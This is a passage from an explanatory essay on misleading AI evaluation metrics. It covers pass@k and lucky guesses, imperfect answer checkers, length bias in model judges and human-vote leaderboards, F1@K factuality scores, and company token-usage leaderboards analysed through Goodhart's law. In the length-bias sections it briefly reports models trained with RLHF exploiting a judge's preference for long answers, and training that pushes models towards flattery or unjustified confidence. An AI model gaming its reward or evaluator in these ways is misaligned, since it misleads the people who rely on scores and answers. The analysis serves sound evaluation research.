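| Starting model | 49.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 44.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 11.9 |

On Reasoning Gym, GRPO ranks first on pass@1 but third on Cover@0.8, behind KL-Cov and PPO. On OMEGA, PPO and GSPO swap ranks. There are no other reversals, so the two measures mostly rank the systems in the same order, with a tau of 0.73 on Reasoning Gym and 0.87 on OMEGA. GRPO's drop is the most convincing change because it leads PPO by less than 2 points on pass@1 but trails it by 7 on Cover@0.8. The differences on OMEGA are small, and the published table gives no margins of error.

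### Wider ability or lucky guesses

A base model may lead at large k because it can solve more problems or because it makes more varied guesses. Guessing is a serious possibility when few answers are plausible. In one OMEGA task on probability, the test problems had only 30 different answers in total, and the starting model scored 100% at k = 8,192. A program that picked at random among 30 answers would score 3% at k = 1 and 99% at k = 128. By k = 68, it would overtake a model that always solved 90% of the problems and never solved the rest.

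Dragoi and colleagues also tried a harder version of this task, where the starting model led the trained ones at large k. It solved many problems at thresholds below 0.01, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply once τ reached 0.025 (one correct answer in 40 attempts), as one would expect if many of its successes were lucky.

Lucky guesses are less likely on competition problems, but still possible. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues used. To guard against this, they removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without working it out, and the curves kept a similar shape. They also read the worked solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five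 of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had at least one for four of six.

Programming results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance, and the starting models still caught up on programming tasks. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole crossover. But when a problem has few possible answers, a score at large k is weak evidence of ability unless someone also checks the reasoning.

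### Finding the correct answer

Even if a system can really solve a problem once in 256 attempts, that ability is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, made this point. On maths problems without an automatic checker, common ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most frequent one, didn't always improve with more attempts.

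*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why. With enough attempts, a vote returns the answer the model gives most often, so it solves only the problems where that answer is correct. Model A gives the correct answer to each problem 10% of the time. If no wrong answer is that common, a vote over many attempts solves every problem. If each problem has a wrong answer that A gives 20% of the time, the vote solves none. Model B solves 40% of the problems in both cases, so which model is better depends on how A's wrong answers are distributed, which pass@k does not measure.

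A program that checks formal mathematical proofs avoids this problem, because any proof it accepts is correct. If it fails to confirm a correct proof, the user can generate more attempts. Most other checkers accept some wrong answers, so each additional attempt is another chance for an error to get through.

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer from models A and B, but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the user stops at the first accepted answer. Per 100 problems, the user then gets:

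| Attempts allowed | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 36.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 18.6 | 8.3 | 39.4 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 16.9 | 39.8 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 66.0 | 29.7 | 39.8 | 38.7 |

A would overtake B at five attempts if the checker were perfect, but with this checker B still gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones at that point. B gains almost nothing after the second attempt, because further attempts at the 60 problems it can't solve produce only errors. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, B is best with two attempts, and A needs 14 to beat it. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, A isn't worth using, since 31% of its accepted answers are wrong however many attempts the user allows.

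*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula. If an attempt is correct with probability p and the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability e, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)e/[p + (1 − p)e]

With e = 0.05, this share is 31% for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 83% for one that it solves 1% of the time. Rarely solved problems are the ones that raise a score at large k, so accepted answers are least reliable on the problems where repeated attempts should help most. Human experts re-marked accepted answers for the paper and confirmed the pattern. The more attempts a model had needed before the checker accepted an answer, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. AI judges underestimated these errors.

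Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy was higher than the share of the weak models' accepted programs that were correct.

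Stroebl and colleagues added one point for a correct program and subtracted four for a wrong one. With this scoring, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models they tested, even if computing was free. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs accepted later came mostly from hard tasks and were more often wrong. The best number of attempts was much higher for some models than for others, particularly when errors did little harm, and the researchers could not explain why. The tasks were simple and the models are now old, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of wrongly accepted programs, including on harder competition problems. METR's study showed that tests for larger projects are imperfect too.

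Adding more tests helps only if the new tests detect errors that the existing ones miss. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined cases in which a model wrote the tests and accepted a false premise about the task. Such tests can lead to the choice of a wrong program even when a correct one is among the candidates. Using 30 tests instead of 5 to choose among 64 programs barely changed the rate of these mistakes on one benchmark and reduced it by less than 3 percentage points on another.

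## Long answers and the number of facts in them

A program can't test advice or a summary the way it can test code. To rank models on these tasks, developers usually show two answers to a person or to another language model (a model judge) and record which one wins. They treat the win rate as a measure of quality, but it also depends on answer length, because longer answers tend to win.

### Why longer answers win

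Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes that people cast during ordinary chatbot conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also preferred answers with more formatting, such as headings and lists, and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful work. These are correlations, so longer answers may have won because better models write more.

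The preference also affects training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in people's preferences. People may choose the longer answer only slightly more often, but a model that learns this pattern can make every answer longer.

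### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval was a popular automatic benchmark for chat models in 2023 and 2024. A model answered 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

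They then used a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It gives the chance that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as

P(win) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in general strength between the tested model (m) and the baseline (b). In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. Dubois and colleagues fitted the regression to the judge's decisions, set the length term to zero, and averaged the resulting probabilities over the instructions.

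Suppose the strength term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the win rate is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, the win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model loses to the baseline.

With this correction, telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also changed the ranking of models considerably. These are four of the models on the leaderboard of March 2024:

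| Model | Answer length relative to baseline | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |

Snorkel-Mistral led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 19 points before the correction and trailed it slightly afterwards. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with developers exploiting the judge's preference for length, as Goodhart's law would predict.

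The corrected ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Voters on Chatbot Arena also favour long answers, so if the improvement is real, the model judge probably favoured them more than the voters do.

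The correction created a new way to cheat, because a developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave its good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a win rate of 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that limits the weight the regression gives to length, which reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

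Ordinary instructions about length still had some effect on length-controlled win rates. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. A six-point difference can move a model past several others, since eight models on the March 2024 leaderboard had rates between 28% and 33%.

### Leaderboards of human votes

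Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, introduced a similar correction in August 2024. Its rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the chance that one system beats the other. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added terms to the model for answer length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists. It divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

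Length had by far the largest effect of these features. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. When Arena later tried controlling for emojis and emotional tone as well, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Scale AI's leaderboard controls for length, formatting and loading time. A model's rank there is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so several models can share a rank. These are some of the ranks among 13 models in September 2025:

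| Model | No control | Length control only | All three controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Controlling for length reverses the order of 10 of the 78 pairs among the 13 models, and another 13 pairs are tied in at least one of the two rankings. Nine of the ten reversals involve Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the longest answers. The correction therefore barely changes the order of the other models, but which model ranks first overall depends on it.

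Arena doesn't apply style control everywhere. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. The historical rankings Arena released in April 2026 include versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, so readers can see whether a model's position depends on the correction.

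### Model judges and reward models

Some newer model judges seem much less sensitive to length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on a set of conversations called MT-Bench and found a length bias of at most about 0.01 in each, roughly a tenth of the effects reported in 2023. The paper warns that the result comes from a single set of judging instructions and may not hold elsewhere.

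*Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger differences between judges by testing padding and useful content separately. Judges chose between an answer and a version of it padded with filler, or between a complete answer and a truncated one. Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer answer whatever it contained. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down the filler but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones, as a good judge should.

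Reward models can also be biased towards either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on solutions to school-level maths problems. One based on an older language model, DeBERTa, chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was verbose, but only 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, including one from AllenAI that scored 81.2% in those cases and 56.2% when the correct solution was verbose. Penalising length would probably make a model that already favours concise solutions worse.

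*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarises several ways to correct a reward model's bias towards long answers. Developers can balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data, or subtract points for length. Another method, ODIN, trains the reward model to produce separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score.

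### What a correction for length removes

A longer answer can be better because it includes a necessary warning, an example or a missing step. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, divides the qualities that win comparisons into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities like correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. According to the summary in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the paper argues that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. However, it measures information by how unpredictable the text is, and an irrelevant or false detail can be as unpredictable as a useful one.

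A regression on length can't separate a judge's preference for additional words from a preference for what they contain. In the earlier example, removing the length term lowers the win rate from 59% to 40%, even if the model's answers were longer only because they explained more. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues likewise describe equal length as a simplifying assumption. A user who wants a full explanation will receive the model's actual answer, and may not care how good it would have been at another length.

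Some evidence suggests that length corrections remove real quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two methods, balancing the training data and separating length from quality. Both made rewards depend less on length but made the reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that suppressing one bias can push training towards others that earn high rewards, such as flattery or unjustified confidence.

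The results in *One Bias After Another* are more encouraging. Its correction raised the accuracy of four of the five reward models, averaged over concise and verbose solutions. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on concise ones. But the DeBERTa model's average accuracy fell from 67% to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so the correction removed some of the model's ability to recognise correct solutions along with its bias.

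Tests of these corrections can miss that kind of damage. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses two sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is the shorter or plainer one. A reward model that always preferred short, plain answers would do very well on both. A fair test also needs pairs in which the longer answer is better.

### Counting supported claims with F1@K

Another approach is to count the facts in an answer instead of its words, so that padding earns nothing. Wei and colleagues did this in 2024 with a score called F1@K. *VERISCORE* (2024), which adopts the same score, uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it. If S of an answer's T claims have support, then

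precision = S/T

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Precision alone would favour very short answers, since a single correct claim scores 100%. Recall rises with the number of supported claims, up to K. The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

Suppose answer A contains 80 claims, 60 of them supported, and answer B contains 20 claims, all supported. A's precision is 0.75 and B's is 1. At K = 64, A's recall is 60/64, or about 0.94, and B's is 20/64, or about 0.31.

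| K | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 27 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 178 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

B ranks first if K is 26 or less, and A ranks first if K is 27 or more, so the choice of K decides the ranking. The value formula compares them more directly. If a supported claim is worth 1, an unsupported one subtracts c and checking takes no effort, A is worth 60 − 20c and B is worth 20. B is better only if an unsupported claim does more than twice as much harm as a supported one does good.

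K also determines whether a model should add claims it is unsure of. For answers with no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

Each additional claim adds 1 to T, and adds 1 to S if it is supported. Until an answer reaches K, a new claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. With K = 64, B scores 0.48, so it would benefit from any claim with more than a 24% chance of being supported. The score can't exceed 1, so this threshold can't exceed 50%, and any claim that is more likely than not to be supported improves the expected score. That may be acceptable in a travel guide, but it's a poor incentive for medical advice. Beyond K, a new claim helps only if it raises precision.

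*HalluLens* (2025) reports a case where precision and F1@K rank different models first. Among the models that Wei and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@K at K = 64 was only 73.5, while GPT-4 Turbo ranked first with 95.0. Haiku's figures imply about 39 supported claims per answer. If K were low enough for both models to reach full recall on every answer, Haiku would probably rank first, because their scores would then differ only in precision.

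For each subject area, *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being compared. This adjusts K to the subject, since a biography usually contains more facts than a short explanation. But adding several wordy models to the comparison raises K, which could reverse the order of two models whose answers haven't changed. The median may also differ from the number of claims a reader needs.

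*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and instead reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. Readers can weigh the two themselves, but they no longer get a single ranking. The combined score is still used, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes an optional setting that combines claim checks with human votes on its text and search leaderboards. By default, factual accuracy has a weight of 25% and votes make up the rest. Arena says this keeps both inaccurate models and accurate but unhelpful ones from reaching the top. A different weight could produce a different order.

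### Which facts an answer should contain

F1@K counts every supported claim equally, so a model can reach K with trivial facts and leave out the fact the user needed. Later measures compare the answer with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of those facts that the answer covers. If the list has ten facts and answer A covers four while answer B covers eight, B has twice A's recall, even though A makes three times as many supported claims.

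*Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its list of facts from documents that a search finds for each question, and gives more weight to important facts. This avoids a fixed K, but the score depends on which documents the search returns and on how the method measures importance. Including a useful fact that none of the documents mention doesn't improve an answer's recall.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticises both kinds of measure for treating an answer as a set of independent true-or-false checks, which ignores how the facts are ordered and grouped. A repair guide could include every correct step and get full marks for recall and precision, yet be useless because the steps are in the wrong order. The paper proposes structured marking schemes that can account for these relations.

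## Token counts as a measure of work

A token count mostly measures how much a system read and wrote while working, whether or not the work succeeded, while the length of an answer at least measures something the user receives. In the first half of 2026, several technology companies had leaderboards that ranked staff by the tokens they used, and some employees used huge numbers of tokens to climb them. By August, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber had all dropped their leaderboards or turned against the idea, according to LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026).

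### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which counted the tokens used by more than 85,000 staff and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". The Information, a technology news site, reported on it on 6 April 2026. The leaderboard went down two days later, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). The closing message gave leaks of its data as the reason, and Meta said the employee had decided to close it without being asked to by the company. LeadDev later reported that Meta had closed it over concerns about rewarding token consumption, which conflicts with Meta's statement.

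The board showed 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, and The State of AI reports that the figure reached 73.7 trillion before the board closed. Gizmodo and SemiAnalysis describe the top user's 281 billion tokens as the total for the 30 days. Munis writes that this person "averaged" 281 billion, but she also treats the number as a total when she estimates the cost at $1.4 million.

The top user's 281 billion tokens are most plausibly a monthly total, which would be about 0.5% of the company's tokens and 400 times the average employee's use. If 281 billion were a daily average, one person would have used 14% of the company's total. A New York Times column reprinted in the Deccan Herald quotes an estimate that one agent running non-stop uses 700 million tokens a week, so even a monthly total of 281 billion would equal the use of more than 90 such agents.

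The token count isn't enough to work out what Meta paid, either. 60 trillion tokens would cost about $300 million at the $5 per million tokens that Munis assumes. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely Orosz estimates $900 million at list prices and thinks the bill could still be $100 million or more after discounts.

Meta already had a separate official dashboard for engineers. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens. In an April memo, however, Bosworth told staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". In June, Meta announced real-time tracking and spending limits in another memo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports that token budgets are due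 to start in 2027.

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, was also built by employees. It ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's coding platform, and gave badges to the most active. On 12 May the Financial Times reported that some employees were running the company's AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking (recounted in Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon closed the board on 29 May, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*).

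Amazon told staff that its internal AI leaderboard had been meant to make them aware of what AI could do, and had succeeded. Employees told 404 Media they suspected that the real reasons for the shutdown were cheating and wasted money. A senior vice president had told staff that the leaderboard created extra costs, and had asked them not to use AI for its own sake. A spokesperson called it an unapproved test version, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). These explanations are compatible, since a leaderboard can get more staff to use AI and later encourage wasteful use.

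According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Amazon replaced the token count with "normalized deployments", meaning useful AI-generated code. If that description is right, the company moved from measuring an input to measuring accepted output.

### How employees inflated their totals

An engineer at Microsoft, which had its own leaderboard, told Orosz about asking an AI questions that the documentation already answered, having it build prototypes only to throw them away, and giving it tasks that would have been faster to do by hand. The aim was to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to top the ranking.

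Salesforce showed staff the minimum they were expected to spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, and let them look up their colleagues' spending. Some developers found the average and spent slightly more. If everyone did this, the average would keep rising with no change in the work. Orosz relies on anonymous interviews, which are good evidence that some developers padded their spending but not of how common this was.

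Amazon said it didn't use token counts to judge performance. But one employee told reporters that they had inflated their usage after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Badges and titles are weak rewards, so fear of a bad review may have been the stronger incentive.

Shopify started a leaderboard in 2025 but avoided much of this, in Orosz's view. The important difference is that its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were doing with their tokens. The company also cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumped, which caught runaway agents. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Shopify did consider AI use in performance reviews, though it said tokens were only one of its measures.

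### Usage as the goal

A company that wants its staff to try a new tool has good reason to count usage, because usage is the result it wants. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, criticised Amazon's incentives but argued that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Orosz himself had defended leaderboards in March as a cheap way to discover new ways of working. Ankit Jain, a company founder quoted by LeadDev, thinks the mistake was to manage performance with a measure meant for introducing the tools.

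This is a reasonable defence of counting users but a weaker one of counting tokens, because once someone has adopted a tool, using more tokens doesn't increase adoption. Claudeonomics listed the top 250 of 85,000 people, or 0.3%, who least needed encouragement. Amazon's separate target, for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week, fits the aim better because a developer who runs an agent all night still counts as one user.

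The choice of token threshold can make AI adoption look high or low. When the programmer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google replied that 40,000 people there used agents each week, and Yegge proposed a standard of four million tokens a day. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, point out that both claims could be true, because a few people use most of the tokens. They suggest reporting the number of weekly users along with the share of engineers who use agents on most working days.

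### Token use and commits at JetBrains

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how closely token use follows output when nobody has set a target. They tracked 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software development tools, for five weeks in June, July and August 2026. The company's systems recorded each engineer's token use, which the researchers compared with the number of commits.

When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. Engineers who used twice as many tokens as other engineers made about 8% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th percentile.

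The published slopes allow a rough estimate of how often rankings by tokens and by commits disagree. They imply a correlation between engineers of about 0.2 between log tokens and log commits. If the logged data are roughly normal, Kendall's tau is about 0.13, and the two measures rank 43% of pairs of engineers in opposite orders.

Commits also measure quantity, so these figures don't show whether heavy users do better or worse work. Commits may also miss some useful work. The study estimates that up to two fifths of token use doesn't vary with the week's commits. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, mostly for analysis, brainstorming, research and planning. But when asked what had made them lose time, about half of those who gave a substantive answer mentioned wrong or poor output, which token counts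 include along with useful work.

Other evidence also indicates that output grows much more slowly than token use. For example, Agarwal and colleagues report that the company that set out to double its pull requests raised its AI spending at least twentyfold. They also report that in September Meta told engineers it would not judge their impact by token counts, and that in October Amazon called token usage a "deeply flawed" measure of teams' AI use.

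High token spending can be a sign that agents are performing poorly. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) tests a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that a developer's token use should cost at least half of their salary. In its simulations, the best ratio of agent costs to developer costs depends on the project, the agents' ability and the harm done by bugs. Agent costs were highest relative to developer costs when the agents performed poorly, and those teams cost less than an all-human team in under half of the scenarios.

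### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can fail when it becomes a target. All four could affect a token leaderboard, and they call for different remedies.

- **Regressional.** A measure combines the thing that matters with unrelated variation, so the people with the highest scores have usually benefited from both. With a correlation of 0.2, an engineer two standard deviations above average in tokens is on average only 0.4 above average in commits. This happens even if everyone is honest, and a more accurate measure reduces it.
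- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds for ordinary values can break down at extreme ones. Someone who uses 400 times the average may be running agents overnight, which is a different activity from using an assistant twice as often as a colleague. Heavy use isn't necessarily wasteful, though. At JetBrains, weekly token use tracked commits most closely among the heaviest users. A company can check extreme cases individually, as Shopify did.
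- **Causal.** A measure can go along with good work without producing it. Bosworth said that his high-spending engineer was 5 to 10 times as productive, but he may use many tokens because he has found good uses for them. Making others use as many wouldn't give them his ideas. An experiment could show whether more use causes more output, whereas a ranking can't.
- **Adversarial.** People who know the measure, and whose goals differ from their employer's, can raise it deliberately. The Microsoft engineer who built prototypes to throw away is an example. A more accurate measure may not help for long, because people adapt to it.

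The first three mechanisms don't require anybody to cheat, so a token count would be a poor measure of performance even if all staff were honest. (The laboratories that spread by publishing also did their damage without cheating.) Closing a public leaderboard removes much of the temptation to pad token counts, but it doesn't make them a better guide to output, so a manager who continues to use them privately will still misjudge people.

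### When a reward draws effort from other work

The measure does harm beyond padding, because time spent on the measured task is taken from other tasks. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analyse this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, where an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others, and the worker decides how to divide the effort.

Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The worker does some of each without a bonus, perhaps from interest or professional pride. The employer then pays a bonus of a for each unit of the first task. Let k be the amount by which one more unit of effort on the first task reduces effort on the second. If costs have a simple quadratic form, with units chosen so that the marginal cost of each task rises by one for each unit of effort on it, the best bonus is

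a = (b₁ − k × b₂)/[1 + Rσ²(1 − k²)]

Here b₁ and b₂ are how much a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, R is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure. The denominator reflects an older argument for weak incentives, that a noisy measure exposes the worker to luck. The subtraction in the numerator comes from adding a second task.

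Suppose the measure has no random error, so the denominator is 1, and k is 0.5. If the two tasks are equally valuable, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what it would be if the second task didn't matter. If the second task is twice as valuable as the first, the best bonus is zero. If it is more valuable still, even a small bonus does harm, because each unit gained on the first task means losing half a unit on the second, where a unit is worth more than twice as much.

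The result depends on k being positive, which means that the tasks compete for the worker's effort. The unmeasured task must also be valuable, and the worker must do some of it without a reward, since otherwise a bonus for the measured task has no unmeasured work to displace. Under these conditions, Holmström and Milgrom advise weakening the incentive on the measured task, in some cases by paying a fixed wage. An employer can also put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a strong incentive for the first doesn't affect the second.

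With tokens, the measured task is using AI, and the unmeasured tasks include choosing what to build, checking the result and helping colleagues. Tokens have no value apart from the work they support, and they cost the company money, so b₁ is zero or negative. If k is positive, the formula gives a negative bonus, which amounts to charging people for their tokens. Spending caps like Uber's and the budgets planned at Meta have a similar effect.

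The model also supports the defence of leaderboards in one situation, when staff are new to AI agents. Practice may then make the rest of the job easier, in which case k is negative and a bonus for usage can be worthwhile. Once people know the tools, more use mainly takes up time and k becomes positive. This suggests that a reward for usage should be small and should end once most staff can use the tools well.

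### A simulation with wasteful and economical users

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated how heavy token use affects results. One language model played an employee who supervised another model's work and decided when to accept it. The researchers told some simulated employees to keep the interaction going and others to get a correct result economically.

| Tasks | Success, heavy use | Success, economical use | Success on hard tasks, heavy use | Success on hard tasks, economical use | Tokens per task, heavy and economical |
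|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.8% | 48.2% | 39.8% | 25.0% | 21,100 and 9,400 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 87.2% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 5,400 and 4,700 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.8% | 92.2% | 88.5% | 95.5% | 2,400 and 1,300 |
| MATH-500 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 42.1% | 5,700 and 4,600 |

Heavy users rank first by tokens on all four sets of tasks, but economical users have a slightly higher success rate on all but the hard programming tasks. In one case, both users' first patches failed the tests. The heavy user asked whether the change would break existing code, which led to a repair, while the economical user accepted the faulty patch. In another case, both first patches were correct, and the heavy user spent about 26,000 more tokens on unnecessary checks.

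The study's instructions prescribed the behaviour, and its simulated employees had no jobs at stake, so it doesn't show that rewarding token use makes people wasteful. When Xu and colleagues stated only the objective, without rules for continuing or stopping, average success was the same and the difference in efficiency was too small to be reliable.

Xu and colleagues propose rewarding verified successes per dollar of computing instead. Extra work then raises the score only if it yields more successes per dollar than the average so far. This rule matches the one in the offspring model, and it suits someone with a fixed budget and plenty of other tasks to spend it on. But it can stop work too early. Suppose a first attempt costs $1 and succeeds half of the time, and another $1 of checking raises the success rate to 65%. Successes per dollar fall from 0.5 to about 0.33, so the check would be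 skipped under this rule. If a success is worth $100, the check adds $15 of value for $1.

*The Harness Effect* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define "token maxing" for systems. A new version qualifies if it uses more tokens per task and gains less quality per extra token than the old version's average quality per token. Even a worthwhile upgrade could meet this definition.

### Models' shares of tokens

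Token counts also appear in comparisons of models. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, publishes how many tokens each model handles. A model's share of these tokens might seem to show how good its users think it is, but it depends on three other things as well: the price, the kind of task and the number of tokens the model uses per task. An invented example with three models shows how far the resulting rankings can differ:

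| Model | Share of tasks completed | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Tasks per day | Tokens per day | Spending per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $10.00 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 2 billion | $20,000 |
| B | 80% | $2.00 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 3 billion | $6,000 |
| C | 60% | $0.50 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 4 billion | $2,000 |

Ranking by tokens reverses the order given by quality or spending (a tau of −1). C leads because it is cheap and people give it many small tasks. B handles half as many tasks as A and ranks ahead of it only because B is wordier. This doesn't mean that users are choosing badly. C may be the best choice for its tasks, even though it fails 40% of the time, if failures are harmless and easy to spot.

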